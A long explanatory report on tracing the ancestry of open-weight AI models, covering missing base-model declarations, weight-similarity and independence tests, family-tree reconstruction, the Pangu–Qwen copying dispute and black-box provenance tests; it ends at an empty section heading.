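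All of these traits are features of a model's description. A fine-tune whose card lists only English may still write passable French, because its base model learned French. The study didn't involve running the models, so Marram's developer can't learn from it how often a hidden behaviour survives fine-tuning.

Missing links can also distort what such a study finds. In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) used the same data to trace where models that handle both images and text come from. Only 50 of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text-generation models were labelled as image-and-text models, while 1,005 of 1,526 fine-tunes of image-and-text models kept that label. Cebrian concludes that the ability enters a family through rare founders and then spreads among their descendants.

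However, about 60% of the image-and-text models had no recorded parent, and Cebrian points out that many such models reuse an existing text model. If their makers had declared those text models as parents, the graph would show more image-reading descendants of text models. The finding that the image-and-text label usually persists once it appears therefore seems more reliable than the finding that it rarely arises from text models.

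### Missing and false declarations

Just under 30% of the models on Hugging Face have a declared parent, according to three counts. Horwitz and colleagues put the share below 30%. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a base-model tag on 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6%, and the share calculated from Wei and colleagues' figures is 29.4%.

Many of the other 70% may have no parent to declare because they were trained from scratch. The site hosts tens of thousands of reinforcement-learning models, many of them small game-playing programs trained this way, as well as failed experiments. A tracker needs the share of true derivatives whose uploaders declare the base, which none of these counts provides.

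The settings files offer a partial substitute. When a program saves a fine-tuned model, it often writes the location of the starting weights into config.json. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, searched these files and the model cards of 317,133 language models and found text of this kind for 93.46% of them. Much of it was useless, such as the path to a temporary folder on the uploader's machine. After discarding what they couldn't match to a public model in their data, they had 150,951 parent-child pairs. The collection may also be incomplete, because it started with 1,048,575 records, exactly the number of rows that fit under the header of an Excel sheet.

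Ajibode and colleagues could identify how people had made a model, for example by fine-tuning or quantisation, in only 47% of cases. They trained a classifier to predict the rest from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its config.json. The number of chains they could trace by method rose from 31,795 to 131,788, and fine-tuning turned out to be heavily under-reported. But the predicted labels can be wrong, and the method only labels known links. Finding missing parents requires the tests for undeclared descent in the next section.

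A missing declaration hides more models when it occurs in the middle of a family than at its edge. If the maker of Clinic-Letters leaves the field blank, everything built on Clinic-Letters also drops out of Marram's recorded family. Suppose 70% of uploaders declare the parent, independently of each other. A tracker could then follow a great-grandchild back to Marram only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of the time. Real families are probably deeper than the recorded ones.

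False declarations add models to family trees where they don't belong. An uploader might list a model used only for comparison, or name a popular base to appear in more searches. Such an entry can join two unrelated families, as can a correctly declared merge. The largest connected group in Wei and colleagues' graph has 299,490 models, 43.7% of the total, and includes BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B, which Google, OpenAI and Alibaba trained separately. Because unrelated models can be in the same group, only an unbroken line of arrows from child to parent is evidence of descent.

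The graph also omits relationships that don't involve copying weights. Developers usually release each size of a model as a separate base, with no link between the sizes. If Marram's flaw came from its training data, a smaller Marram trained on the same data could have it too, and nothing in the family tree would show this.

### Correcting the count with a sample

A hand-checked sample can correct the total, though it can't fill in the tree. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose that 1,000 public models declare Marram as their direct base. The tracker draws a random sample from all public models with Marram's layout, whether or not they declare a base. For each one, the tracker reads the card and settings, writes to the uploader if necessary, and tests the weights if doubt remains. If 200 models in the sample turn out to be direct derivatives of Marram, and the uploaders of 140 declared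 it, the declaration rate is 70%:

true derivatives ≈ 1,000 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1,430

With only 200 cases, the real rate could easily be anywhere from about 64% to 76%, so the tracker should report a range of roughly 1,310 to 1,570.

This assumes that all 1,000 declarations are true. If a second sample, drawn from the declared derivatives, shows that 5% of them are false, the estimate becomes 950 ÷ 0.70, or about 1,360. In general:

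N = n × p ÷ d

Here n is the number of declared derivatives, p is the share of those declarations that are true, and d is the share of actual derivatives that their uploaders declare.

Using one rate for all types can miscount each type, even when the total is right. Software usually records an adapter's base, so adapters probably have a higher rate than full fine-tunes. Suppose the 1,000 declared derivatives are 600 adapters with a rate of 95% and 400 fine-tunes with a rate of 50%. The true numbers are then about 632 adapters and 800 fine-tunes. A single rate of 70% would give about the same total, 1,430, but would put fine-tunes at 571, a minority instead of the majority. The tracker should estimate the rate separately for each type.

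The sample also mustn't favour popular models, because that would probably make the declaration rate look too high. In the data of Ajibode and colleagues, models with a traceable parent averaged 4,664 downloads and the others 3,448. The team examined 384 random models by hand, about the number needed for a margin of error of five percentage points, but they were looking for keywords that reveal how people made a model. As far as these studies show, nobody has yet published a similar check of how often uploaders declare the base model, though it would take little work and be very useful.

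The correction helps only a little with the warning itself, because Marram's developer learns that about 430 derivatives are missing from the list, but not which ones. Nguyen and colleagues probably also undercounted the descendants of flagged models, because they relied on base-model tags.

Horwitz and colleagues consider forced documentation, such as requiring uploaders to fill in the field, "doomed to fail", because programmers have long agreed that documenting code is good practice and rarely do it. They add that a new rule would do nothing for the millions of models already online. The objection about existing models is hard to answer, but the one about programmers' habits is weaker for this field, since software can fill it in without any effort from the uploader.

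### Finding harmful variants

Public listings can also reveal models made for abuse, if their makers advertise them. The most thorough search, reported in *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), looked for models that produce deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. It covered Hugging Face and Civitai, a site where people share image generators.

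On Civitai, the researchers collected every model whose uploader had tagged it "Celebrity", after an initial check showed that the tag almost always meant a model for making realistic images of a real person. At the end of 2024 there were 34,439 such models, with 14,908,183 downloads in total. Four in five were tagged as LoRA adapters. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

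The team then searched titles on both sites for variants of two popular families of image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They dropped rarely downloaded models and plain copies, then labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand from their names and descriptions, without generating any images.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion variants checked | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Deepfake models among them | 11 | 799 |
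| Flux variants checked | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Deepfake models among them | 186 | 1,085 |

About 96% of the deepfake models depicted women. The Civitai models in this group had about 1.5 million lifetime downloads, and the Hugging Face models had about 78,000 a month, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

The title search found fewer than 2,000 deepfake models on Civitai, although the tag had turned up more than 34,000. The title search was much narrower, since it required the base's name in the title and at least 250 downloads. Even so, the gap suggests that searching by name alone can miss many variants. Counts based on the tag can also be wrong, because uploaders can misuse or omit it. Some models may appear on both sites, and neither search could find models that people share privately. Hawkins and colleagues reasonably treat their totals as a fraction of the problem.

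Both sites had rules that should have limited these models. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, but it seemed to act mainly on complaints, and nearly 200 deepfake models were still online in December 2024. Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, but in practice the rule covered the sample images on a model's page, so a model with tame samples could stay up whatever its purpose. Civitai was stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no models for realistic images of minors. In May 2025, after the period the study covers, Civitai banned models of real people altogether.

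Rules like these also change what a tracker can see. Few titles openly mentioned sexual use, but tags and descriptions often hinted at it, and the researchers suspect that uploaders were disguising the purpose to stay within the terms. A stricter ban gives uploaders more reason to drop revealing tags, so if the number of tagged models falls, there may be fewer such models, or uploaders may be hiding them better.

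The listings show who is uploading. The 34,439 tagged models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of those accounts had posted a single model, while one had posted 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning prolific uploaders as well as deleting individual models. Bans would be quick to carry out, but a banned user can open another account.

Deleting an original also leaves its repackaged copies online. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Each had been repackaged 2.4 times on average, for a total of more than 8,000 copies. A repository that removes an original can use the base-model field to find only the copies whose uploaders filled it in truthfully.

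## Testing descent when the weights can be inspected

Tern-8B has the same layout as Marram-8B, but its record lists only a temporary folder on the uploader's computer as its base model. Marram's developer needs to know whether Tern was derived from Marram, and the uploader may not answer messages. Since Tern's weights are public, the developer can compare them with Marram's.

### Why relatives have similar weights

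Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps. Two teams that start from different random weights end up with weights that look unrelated, even if they use the same design and text and their models behave alike. Part of the reason is that the neurons in a layer, the small units that do its arithmetic, have no natural order, so neuron 12 in one model may do the job that neuron 3,051 does in another. Fine-tuning starts from finished weights and usually changes them only slightly, so neuron 12 keeps roughly the same job.

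A common measure of resemblance is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, measured a similarity of 0.998 between Mistral-7B and a heavily quantised copy. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, tested whether models' weights resemble each other because of a shared random start or shared training text. They trained four small models, using two random starts and two collections of text. The weights were clearly related when models had the same start, even if the texts differed, but showed no significant relation when the starts differed, even if the text was the same.

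Weight tests therefore detect a shared starting point. They can't detect distillation, because a model trained on Marram's answers starts from its own random weights. They will also show a relation between two models that one developer trained from the same random starting weights, although neither descends from the other.

### Testing for independence

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, frame the comparison as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the two models are independent, meaning that they were trained from separate random starts. The test measures how similar the weights are and converts the result into a p-value, the probability of a similarity at least this high if the null hypothesis is true. A very low p-value is evidence that the models are related, but it isn't the probability that they are unrelated.

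Calculating a p-value requires knowing how similar unrelated models tend to be. Training Marram again from hundreds of random starts would answer that at an absurd cost. Zhu and colleagues get the same information by shuffling neurons:

1. Measure the distance between Marram's weights and Tern's.
2. Make a copy of Marram with the neurons of each layer in a random order, moving their connections along with them. The copy gives exactly the same answers as Marram.
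3. Measure the distance between the copy and Tern.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 99 copies.
5. Count the copies that are at least as close to Tern as the real Marram is, add one, and divide by 100.

If Tern is independent, the real order of Marram's neurons is just one random order among many, and the real Marram is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere between. If Tern is a fine-tune, its neuron 12 still matches Marram's neuron 12, and shuffling destroys the match. The real Marram then comes first. With T copies, of which k are at least as close as the original:

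p = (1 + k) ÷ (T + 1)

With 99 copies, the p-value can't go below 0.01, and reaching one in a million would take 999,999 copies. The calculation assumes that Marram's training treated all positions in a layer alike, as standard methods do. It assumes nothing about how Tern's uploader trained Tern, so an unusual training method there can't cause a false accusation.

A faster version needs no copies. It pairs each neuron in Marram with a similar one in Tern, using every neuron once. In related models, neuron 1 mostly pairs with neuron 1 and neuron 2 with neuron 2, while in unrelated models the pairing is random. A standard formula gives the probability that a random pairing would follow the original order so closely. Each layer yields its own p-value, and Fisher's method combines them:

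X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

If the models are independent, X computed over L layers follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom, so we can convert X into a single p-value. Weak evidence from many layers adds up quickly. If each of 32 layers has a p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value is about 0.00000002.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the layout of Meta's Llama 7B. The tests separated the 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones. For related pairs, the faster version gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can handle. These pairs included Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model that received 37.5% as much extra training as Llama 2's original training. Comparing the models' answers worked much worse. CodeLlama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the original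 Llama's did, even though CodeLlama descends from Llama 2 and Meta trained the original Llama separately.

They also trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starts. None of the 16 p-values showed a significant relation between the two at the usual strict thresholds. The lowest was 0.027, which is unremarkable among that many.

### Reordered neurons and altered designs

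Shuffling also makes it easy to cheat. If the uploader reorders Tern's neurons before publishing, Tern answers exactly as before, but its neuron 12 no longer corresponds to Marram's, so the tests above will probably miss the relation.

For this case Zhu and colleagues built a test that doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. Many current language models have layers in which two grids of weights, the "gate" and "up" projections, read the same input, and the model multiplies their results neuron by neuron. Anyone who reorders one grid apparently has to reorder the other in the same way, or the model's answers change. The tester runs the same text through both models and matches the neurons of one to those of the other, first by their gate results and then by their up results. The two matchings agree if the models are related, whatever order the uploader chose, and agree no more than expected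 by chance if they are unrelated.

The results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and every related pair scored practically zero, but nobody has proved that the result is a valid p-value. Zhu and colleagues also replaced one block of neurons in Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, with a block twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original. They did this for each of the 32 layers in turn, and the test still found the relation to Llama 2 every time.

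When a model's design has no gate, the tester can train a small gated stand-in to imitate a block from each model and compare the stand-ins. GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes scored 3 × 10⁻⁶¹, while unrelated pairs scored between 0.36 and 0.77. The test can also compare every layer of one model with every layer of another, which helps when somebody has removed layers. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the comparison indicated which layers Meta had kept.

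Zhang and Goldstein mostly look at a different part of the model, the table that holds a row of numbers for each word piece in the vocabulary. They find the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's, then compute a score, c, for how closely that rotation resembles a simple reordering of the n columns. The p-value comes from this approximate bound:

ln p ≤ ln(n!) − c² ÷ 2

The term n! is the number of possible reorderings, and it corrects for having picked the best one. In one experiment, researchers discarded a small Qwen model's vocabulary table, which had 896 columns, and trained the model with a different vocabulary. For n = 896, ln(n!) is about 5,199. After 1.64 billion tokens of training, c was 94.5, so c² ÷ 2 was 4,465, less than ln(n!), and there was no evidence of a relation. After 3.28 billion tokens, c was 179.6 and the p-value was around 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. Further training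 made the descent easier to detect because the new table had to fit the old layers.

Adding random noise to the vocabulary table also does little to hide a model's descent. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the weights to the table of another small model, Qwen3-0.6B, the model's score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 50% to 27%, close to guessing, while the descent test's score fell by 0.2%.

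Someone with more skill can rotate the weights in ways that leave the answers unchanged. Bin Adil and Aamir concede that this defeats three of their four measures. The fourth uses singular values, which describe how strongly a grid of weights stretches its input and stay the same under rotation. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) base their whole test on values of this kind and report fewer false positives than earlier methods. Still, a negative result from any of these tests is weaker evidence than a positive one, especially if the uploader had a reason to hide something.

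### Rebuilding a family tree from weights

Suppose Zhu and colleagues' tests show that Marram, Clinic-Letters and Tern are all related. Tern could be a child of Marram or of Clinic-Letters, and the tests can't distinguish these two cases.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, try to recover the whole tree without declarations. They first measure the distance between the weights of every pair of models and group the models into families. Within a family, parents and children are usually the closest pairs. In one family of 21 models, the correlation between weight distance and the number of steps separating two models was 0.99.

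Adapters need a different measure, the number of independent directions in which two grids of weights differ. An adapter with eight columns can change a grid in at most eight such directions, so its distance from the base is at most eight. Two such adapters on the same base can differ from each other by up to 16, which identifies them as siblings.

Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. For that, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. They observed that kurtosis rises during broad initial training and falls during specialised fine-tuning. Between a model and its fine-tune, the one with the higher kurtosis should therefore be the parent. They combine the clues into a cost for each possible arrow:

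cost = distance + penalty if the arrow contradicts the kurtosis rule

An algorithm then gives every model except the root exactly one parent, choosing the arrows with the lowest total score. The researchers tested the method mainly on image classifiers they had fine-tuned themselves, so they knew the true trees. They counted an arrow as correct only if it joined the right models in the right direction.

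| Test set | Correct arrows |
|---|---|
| 105 models with adapters of varying size | 100% |
| 105 models with adapters of one size | 96% |
| 105 full fine-tunes | 94% |
| 105 models, adapters and full fine-tunes mixed | 83% (the paper's text has 90%) |
| One family of 121 models over five generations | 79% |

The method made one mistake on five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It identified version 1.4 as a descendant of version 1.3, but the two were siblings.

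These results are good, but the test conditions were favourable. Horwitz and colleagues told the program how many families there were and whether each model came from broad or specialised training. They allowed only one parent per model, which excludes merges, and did not try the method on a whole repository. The kurtosis rule does much worse on language models. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, found that it correctly identified which model was the parent in 74.4% of parent-child pairs, against 50% for guessing. The full method identified the original base in only three of 16 families.

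### Which of two models came first

Li and colleagues predict which of two models is the parent by using a third member of the family, which they call a witness. If the models are places on a map, Marram is in the middle and its fine-tunes are scattered around it. Two fine-tunes usually lie in unrelated directions from Marram, but from either fine-tune, Marram and the other fine-tune lie in roughly the same direction. From each of the two models being compared, the method measures how similar the direction to the other model is to the direction to the witness. The model with the lower similarity is the predicted parent.

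Let r be the cosine similarity between the changes that produced the child and the witness, and let s be the size of the child's change divided by the witness's. Then:

overlap seen from the parent = r

overlap seen from the child = (s − r) ÷ √(s² + 1 − 2sr)

If the changes are unrelated and equally large, then r = 0, s = 1, and the overlaps are 0 and 0.71. The rule gives the right answer whenever r is less than s ÷ 2.

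The main test covered 176 language models: 16 bases and 160 descendants. The overlap averaged 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the child. With a single witness, the method got the direction of descent right in 95.3% of the 1,542 combinations of parent, child and witness. Of the 73 wrong answers, 34 came from one family of very small models. Averaging over all available witnesses raised accuracy to 99.4%. The method's errors came from fine-tunes that had moved in similar directions, or from children that had changed very little compared with the witness.

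The formula also implies that the method can name the wrong parent when the witness descends from the child. Suppose somebody fine-tunes Clinic-Letters again to make Clinic-Letters-2, and a tester uses that model as the witness. If the two rounds of fine-tuning make equally large, unrelated changes, the overlap between the directions to the other two models is 0.71 from Marram and 0 from Clinic-Letters, so the method wrongly names Clinic-Letters as the parent. These figures barely cover this case because most of the models in the study were direct children of a base, where it can't happen. A tester should therefore prefer witnesses known to come from another branch of the family.

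The study checked its results against Hugging Face model cards, which can be wrong. Telling parent-child pairs from sibling pairs was harder than finding the direction of descent, with an average accuracy of 82.4% across the two types. The method can usually tell that a merged model descends from the family's original base model, but it doesn't identify which models were merged.

Bin Adil and Aamir can often do that if they have a list of candidates. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, so a sample of the merged weights should be about the same mixture of samples from the parents:

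merge ≈ a₁ × parent₁ + a₂ × parent₂ + …, where the shares a₁, a₂, … add up to 1

Monarch-7B's maker had published its parents' shares as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the calculation recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The list of candidate parents has to be complete. When the list for another model omitted its true parent, the calculation gave a grandparent a share of 0.44, which reflected shared ancestry rather than the mix used to make the model.

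### From one test to 250 million

Testing Tern against Marram is one comparison. A regulator that wanted to know the origins of everything on Hugging Face would need far more, and even a rare error would then occur often. Suppose that there are 2.5 million models and that a test wrongly reports a relation for one unrelated pair in 10,000:

| Plan | Comparisons | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Every model against Marram | 2.5 million | 250 |
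| Every model against its three likeliest bases | 7.5 million | 750 |
| Every model against 100 bases | 250 million | 25,000 |
| Every model against every other | 3.1 trillion | 312 million |

These totals treat nearly all the pairs as unrelated. In the plan with 100 bases, a model that descends from none of them has about a 1% chance of being wrongly identified as a descendant. If 1,430 models descend from Marram and the test finds them all, the 250 false positives in the first plan make up about 15% of the list. That error rate is tolerable in a flaw warning but not in a list of alleged copies.

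Computing time also rules out testing all pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir's program takes about two minutes to read 100 to 300 megabytes of a model of about 15 gigabytes. Doing this for 2.5 million models would take one machine 9.5 years, or 1,000 machines three and a half days. At 1,000 comparisons a second, one machine would then need another three days to make the 250 million comparisons with known bases, or 99 years to compare all pairs.

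A program can quickly read a model's number of layers, the shapes of its grids and its vocabulary, and skip bases that don't fit. This shortlist reduces both the work and the number of errors, but the error rate may be higher among the remaining pairs, because models with the same layout are probably the easiest to confuse. A shortlist can also exclude the true parent. The makers of SOLAR-10.7B built its 48 layers from the 32 in Mistral-7B, using some twice. Bin Adil and Aamir's program found no match because the numbers of layers differed. Zhang and Goldstein's slower comparison of individual layers found Mistral's first 24 and last 24 layers in SOLAR. Models with unusual layouts therefore need the slower test.

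Stricter thresholds help even more when the p-values are reliable. To expect only one false positive in 250 million comparisons, a tester should accept only p-values below 1 ÷ 250,000,000, or 4 × 10⁻⁹. The shuffling test with 99 copies can't produce a p-value below 0.01, and a threshold at that level would produce 2.5 million false positives. Zhu and colleagues' faster test can meet the stricter threshold because ordinary fine-tunes have p-values hundreds of orders of magnitude below it.

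If a test has no proven p-values, its error rate has to be measured, and the existing experiments are far too small for this. Bin Adil and Aamir had no false positives in 107 unrelated pairs, which they sensibly read as "no errors at this scale". When N independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ N, here 2.8%. That would mean 7 million false positives in 250 million comparisons. Showing that the rate is below one in 250 million would take about 750 million unrelated pairs with no errors. Li and colleagues also ran an existing test that relies only on querying the models. It produced one false positive in 2,400 unrelated pairs, a rate that would give about 104,000 in 250 million.

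Bin Adil and Aamir designed their program to be cautious about reporting a match. It estimates the probability that a model descends from each of 37 bases, reports a match only at 0.90 or above, and calls anything between 0.50 and 0.90 unresolved. In their benchmark, every true match scored at least 0.94 and no false match scored above 0.66. They warn that the probabilities are less reliable than the ranking because they used artificial examples to set the scale.

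Even a p-value of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is evidence only against coincidence. The match could still come from a mislabelled file, a programming mistake or two models that started from the same random weights, all of which are much more likely than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Before naming anyone, an investigator should download the files again, repeat the comparison with a different test and ask the uploader for an explanation.

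### Pangu and Qwen

Huawei published the 72 billion weights of its language model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub and claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its groups of neurons for each piece of text. The alleged copying would have involved converting Qwen2.5-14B to this design, which it doesn't have, and then training it further.

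*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) used a very simple measure, the standard deviation, which shows how widely a set of values is spread. It calculated this in every layer for each of the four grids of weights that control how the model relates words to each other. This produced four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among 12 models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. As a further clue, zhangxinyue (2025) reported that a copyright notice in Huawei's published code named Alibaba's Qwen team.

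Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. According to The Decoder, the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own hardware and had not continued the training of another company's model. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab also said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though archived copies remain.

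The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of the Qwen team's code, which is compatible with Huawei's statement. It is weak evidence about where the weights came from, because a developer can run borrowed code on weights it has trained itself.

The correlation is stronger evidence, but Yoon and colleagues didn't establish how often independent models reach 0.927. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, too few to rule out an error rate of a few per cent. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so the curves don't measure descent alone. Each curve also has only one point per layer, and curves can rise or fall together, and so correlate strongly, for reasons other than descent, such as similar training recipes.

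Zhang and Goldstein later included the method in a benchmark, where it found 99.2% of related pairs at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. That makes it a useful screening test and strengthens the case for investigating Pangu, but this measure alone doesn't justify a public accusation of theft. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among models of "unclear origin".

The dispute over the weights therefore remains open, but it could be resolved. Both models are public, and converting a model to a mixture of experts doesn't necessarily hide its descent. When Alibaba openly converted one of its own small Qwen models, Zhang and Goldstein's test linked the two versions with a p-value of 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹. A neutral laboratory could run several such tests on Pangu and publish the results beside those for models known to be related and models known to be unrelated. Huawei could help by releasing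 early versions of the model and its training records.

### Labels of national origin

Descent also matters to buyers who avoid models from a particular country. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, August 2026) reports research from the network-equipment company Cisco, which found that country-of-origin labels can hide the earlier models that a product is built on, along with inherited behaviour and possible security risks. An American company could fine-tune Qwen and truthfully describe the result as an American product, and a buyer who checked only the developer's address would miss the Chinese base.

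A weight test can identify a model's base if the buyer or the supplier has access to the weight files. It can't show whether the model is dangerous or was distilled from a Chinese model, so a buyer who cares about both has to test the model's behaviour and ask how the developer obtained the training data.

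## Identifying a model that can only be questioned

The tests in the last section don't work on a hosted service, because outsiders can't get its weights. Suppose one such service, Quill, writes the text for the clinic's letter tool. Marram's developer suspects that Quill runs a fine-tuned Marram, in which case the clinic needs the warning. The developer can only send Quill text and read the replies, which researchers call black-box access.

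Asking Quill which model it runs is unreliable because an operator can put a name in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before every user's message. Some models also come with a default system prompt that names them. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) point out in *Stemma* that the standard formatting for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models inserts "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" if nobody supplies another system prompt. Comparing Quill's answers with Marram's is a better approach.

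### Comparing answers with those of unrelated models

All competent models agree some of the time, because many sentences have an obvious next word. A tester therefore also needs control models, which have similar abilities and purposes to the candidate parent but are not ancestors of the suspect. The general procedure is:

1. Write prompts that many different words could follow.
2. Send them to the suspect, the candidate parent and the control models.
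3. For the candidate and each control, calculate the share of prompts on which its answer matches the suspect's.
4. Check whether the candidate's share exceeds every control's by more than chance would explain, at an error rate chosen in advance.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this into a full test that needs no weights, probabilities or training data. Their prompts are unfinished sentences of five to 20 words, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". They compare only the most likely first token of each answer. If a service's output is partly random, the tester can send the same prompt repeatedly and take the most common answer.

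Here is an invented result for Quill with 200 prompts:

| Model | Same next word as Quill | z, Marram against this model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marram | 116 (58%) | | |
| Control A | 82 (41%) | 3.4 | 0.0003 |
| Control B | 74 (37%) | 4.2 | 0.00001 |
| Control C | 66 (33%) | 5.0 | 0.0000003 |
| Control D | 60 (30%) | 5.6 | 0.00000001 |

The z column measures the gap between two shares in units of the variation that chance would produce:

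z = (μ − μc) ÷ √(2m(1 − m) ÷ T)

Here μ is Marram's share, μc is the control's, m is the average of the two and T is the number of prompts. For Control A, the gap is 0.17 and the expected variation is 0.05, so z is 3.4.

Any of the four comparisons could produce a low p-value by chance, so Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction. For an overall error rate of 5%, the lowest p-value has to be at most 0.05 ÷ 4, the next 0.05 ÷ 3, then 0.05 ÷ 2 and finally 0.05. All four are well below their thresholds, so the test identifies Quill's model as a descendant of Marram.

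Now suppose the developer adds Control E, which another company trained separately on medical letters, and Control E agrees with Quill on 105 prompts, or 52.5%. The z-value for Marram against Control E is only 1.1 and the p-value is 0.13, so the test no longer shows a match. If the developer sends 3,000 prompts and the percentages stay the same, z rises to 4.3, the p-value falls to about 0.00001, and the test shows a match again.

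The larger sample shows beyond reasonable doubt that Quill's answers are closer to Marram's than to Control E's. But this could be because Quill is descended from Marram or because the two were trained on similar text. The 5% error rate accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, not for the risk of wrongly inferring descent from similarity.

### How often the comparison is right

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections of models from Hugging Face. The first had ten well-known models with roughly one to four billion weights and 100 of their fine-tunes. The second had 57 smaller original models and 383 derivatives, along with models that had no known parent. The test had to pick the right parent from the whole list of originals:

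| Collection | Prompts | Reported matches that were correct | Derivatives matched to their parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | 500 | 100% | 81% |
| Larger models | 2,000 | 98% | 89% |
| Smaller models | 500 | 95% | 56% |
| Smaller models | 2,000 | 92% | 77% |

When the researchers used more prompts, they found more of the true relationships but also reported more false ones, for the same reason as in the Control E example. When they tested for one named parent, almost every reported match was correct. However, the wrong parents in that experiment were random models from the list, and a real dispute is more likely to involve two models that resemble each other. As with weight tests, the share of matches that are false also grows when few suspects are real derivatives.

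Too few controls can make the test unreliable. With four controls picked at random, only 55% of reported matches were correct in the first collection and under 10% in the second, which included models specialised for fields such as medicine and programming. A tester who suspects a medical service should therefore include medical models among the controls.

Choosing prompts on which the known models tend to disagree reduced the number needed from 3,000 to about 500, with similar accuracy. This makes the p-values inexact, because the prompts are no longer a random sample.

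### Looking for shared mistakes

Comparing single words works badly when the model being identified is a chat service. A base language model continues an unfinished sentence, but a chat model may reply with a question about what the user wants. Stemma, published in July 2026, uses multiple-choice questions instead, so replies can be compared by the option chosen even when their wording differs. It is named after the family trees of manuscripts that scholars reconstruct from textual variations passed from copy to copy.

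To build a fingerprint, the tester needs the probabilities that the candidate parent assigns to each option. For an open-weight model such as Marram, anyone can calculate these. The tester gives the model 3,000 questions from a public exam collection called MMLU, showing each one four times with the options in a different order. A question is useful if it meets three conditions:

- The model picks the same wrong option in more than half of the orders.
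- On average, it gives that option at least as much probability as the strongest alternative.
- An unrelated model picks that option less than half the time.

Right answers are poor evidence of a model's identity because good models share them. An unusual wrong answer is better evidence, just as it would be if two students handed in the same one. The tester ranks the remaining questions, favoring those that draw confident, unusual mistakes, and keeps the best 40.

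The tester then asks the suspect the 40 questions in all four orders, which takes 160 queries. The suspect's score is the share of its answers that repeat the parent's mistakes, and unreadable answers count as mismatches. Before running this test, the tester uses 100 other questions to try six wordings and find one that gets readable answers. Trying all six on all 100 questions would take another 600 queries, so this step can require more queries than the test itself.

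In one illustration, Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with its chat version and with an unrelated Qwen model. On 40 random questions, the chat version made the same choice as Qwen2.5-7B 32 times and the unrelated model 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the figures were 39 and 10.

The main experiment used 56 public models in seven families, each with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Each family had an original model, a chat version and six other variants, including fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised copies. Of the 770 pairs tested, 98 were related. Stemma found 86 of these (87.8%) with the threshold set so that at most 1% of unrelated pairs scored above it. Random questions found only 14.3% at the same false-positive rate.

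The researchers set that threshold using the same pairs they were scoring. Someone testing Quill would have to set it beforehand, by building Marram's fingerprint and scoring models known to be unrelated. The 672 unrelated pairs also came from only 56 models, so they are weaker evidence about rare errors than 672 separate models would be.

A match also doesn't identify the parent. In the study, any two members of a family counted as related, including siblings, so a high score would mean only that Quill runs a model from Marram's family, possibly a fine-tune of Clinic-Letters.

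### Returning a set of possible parents

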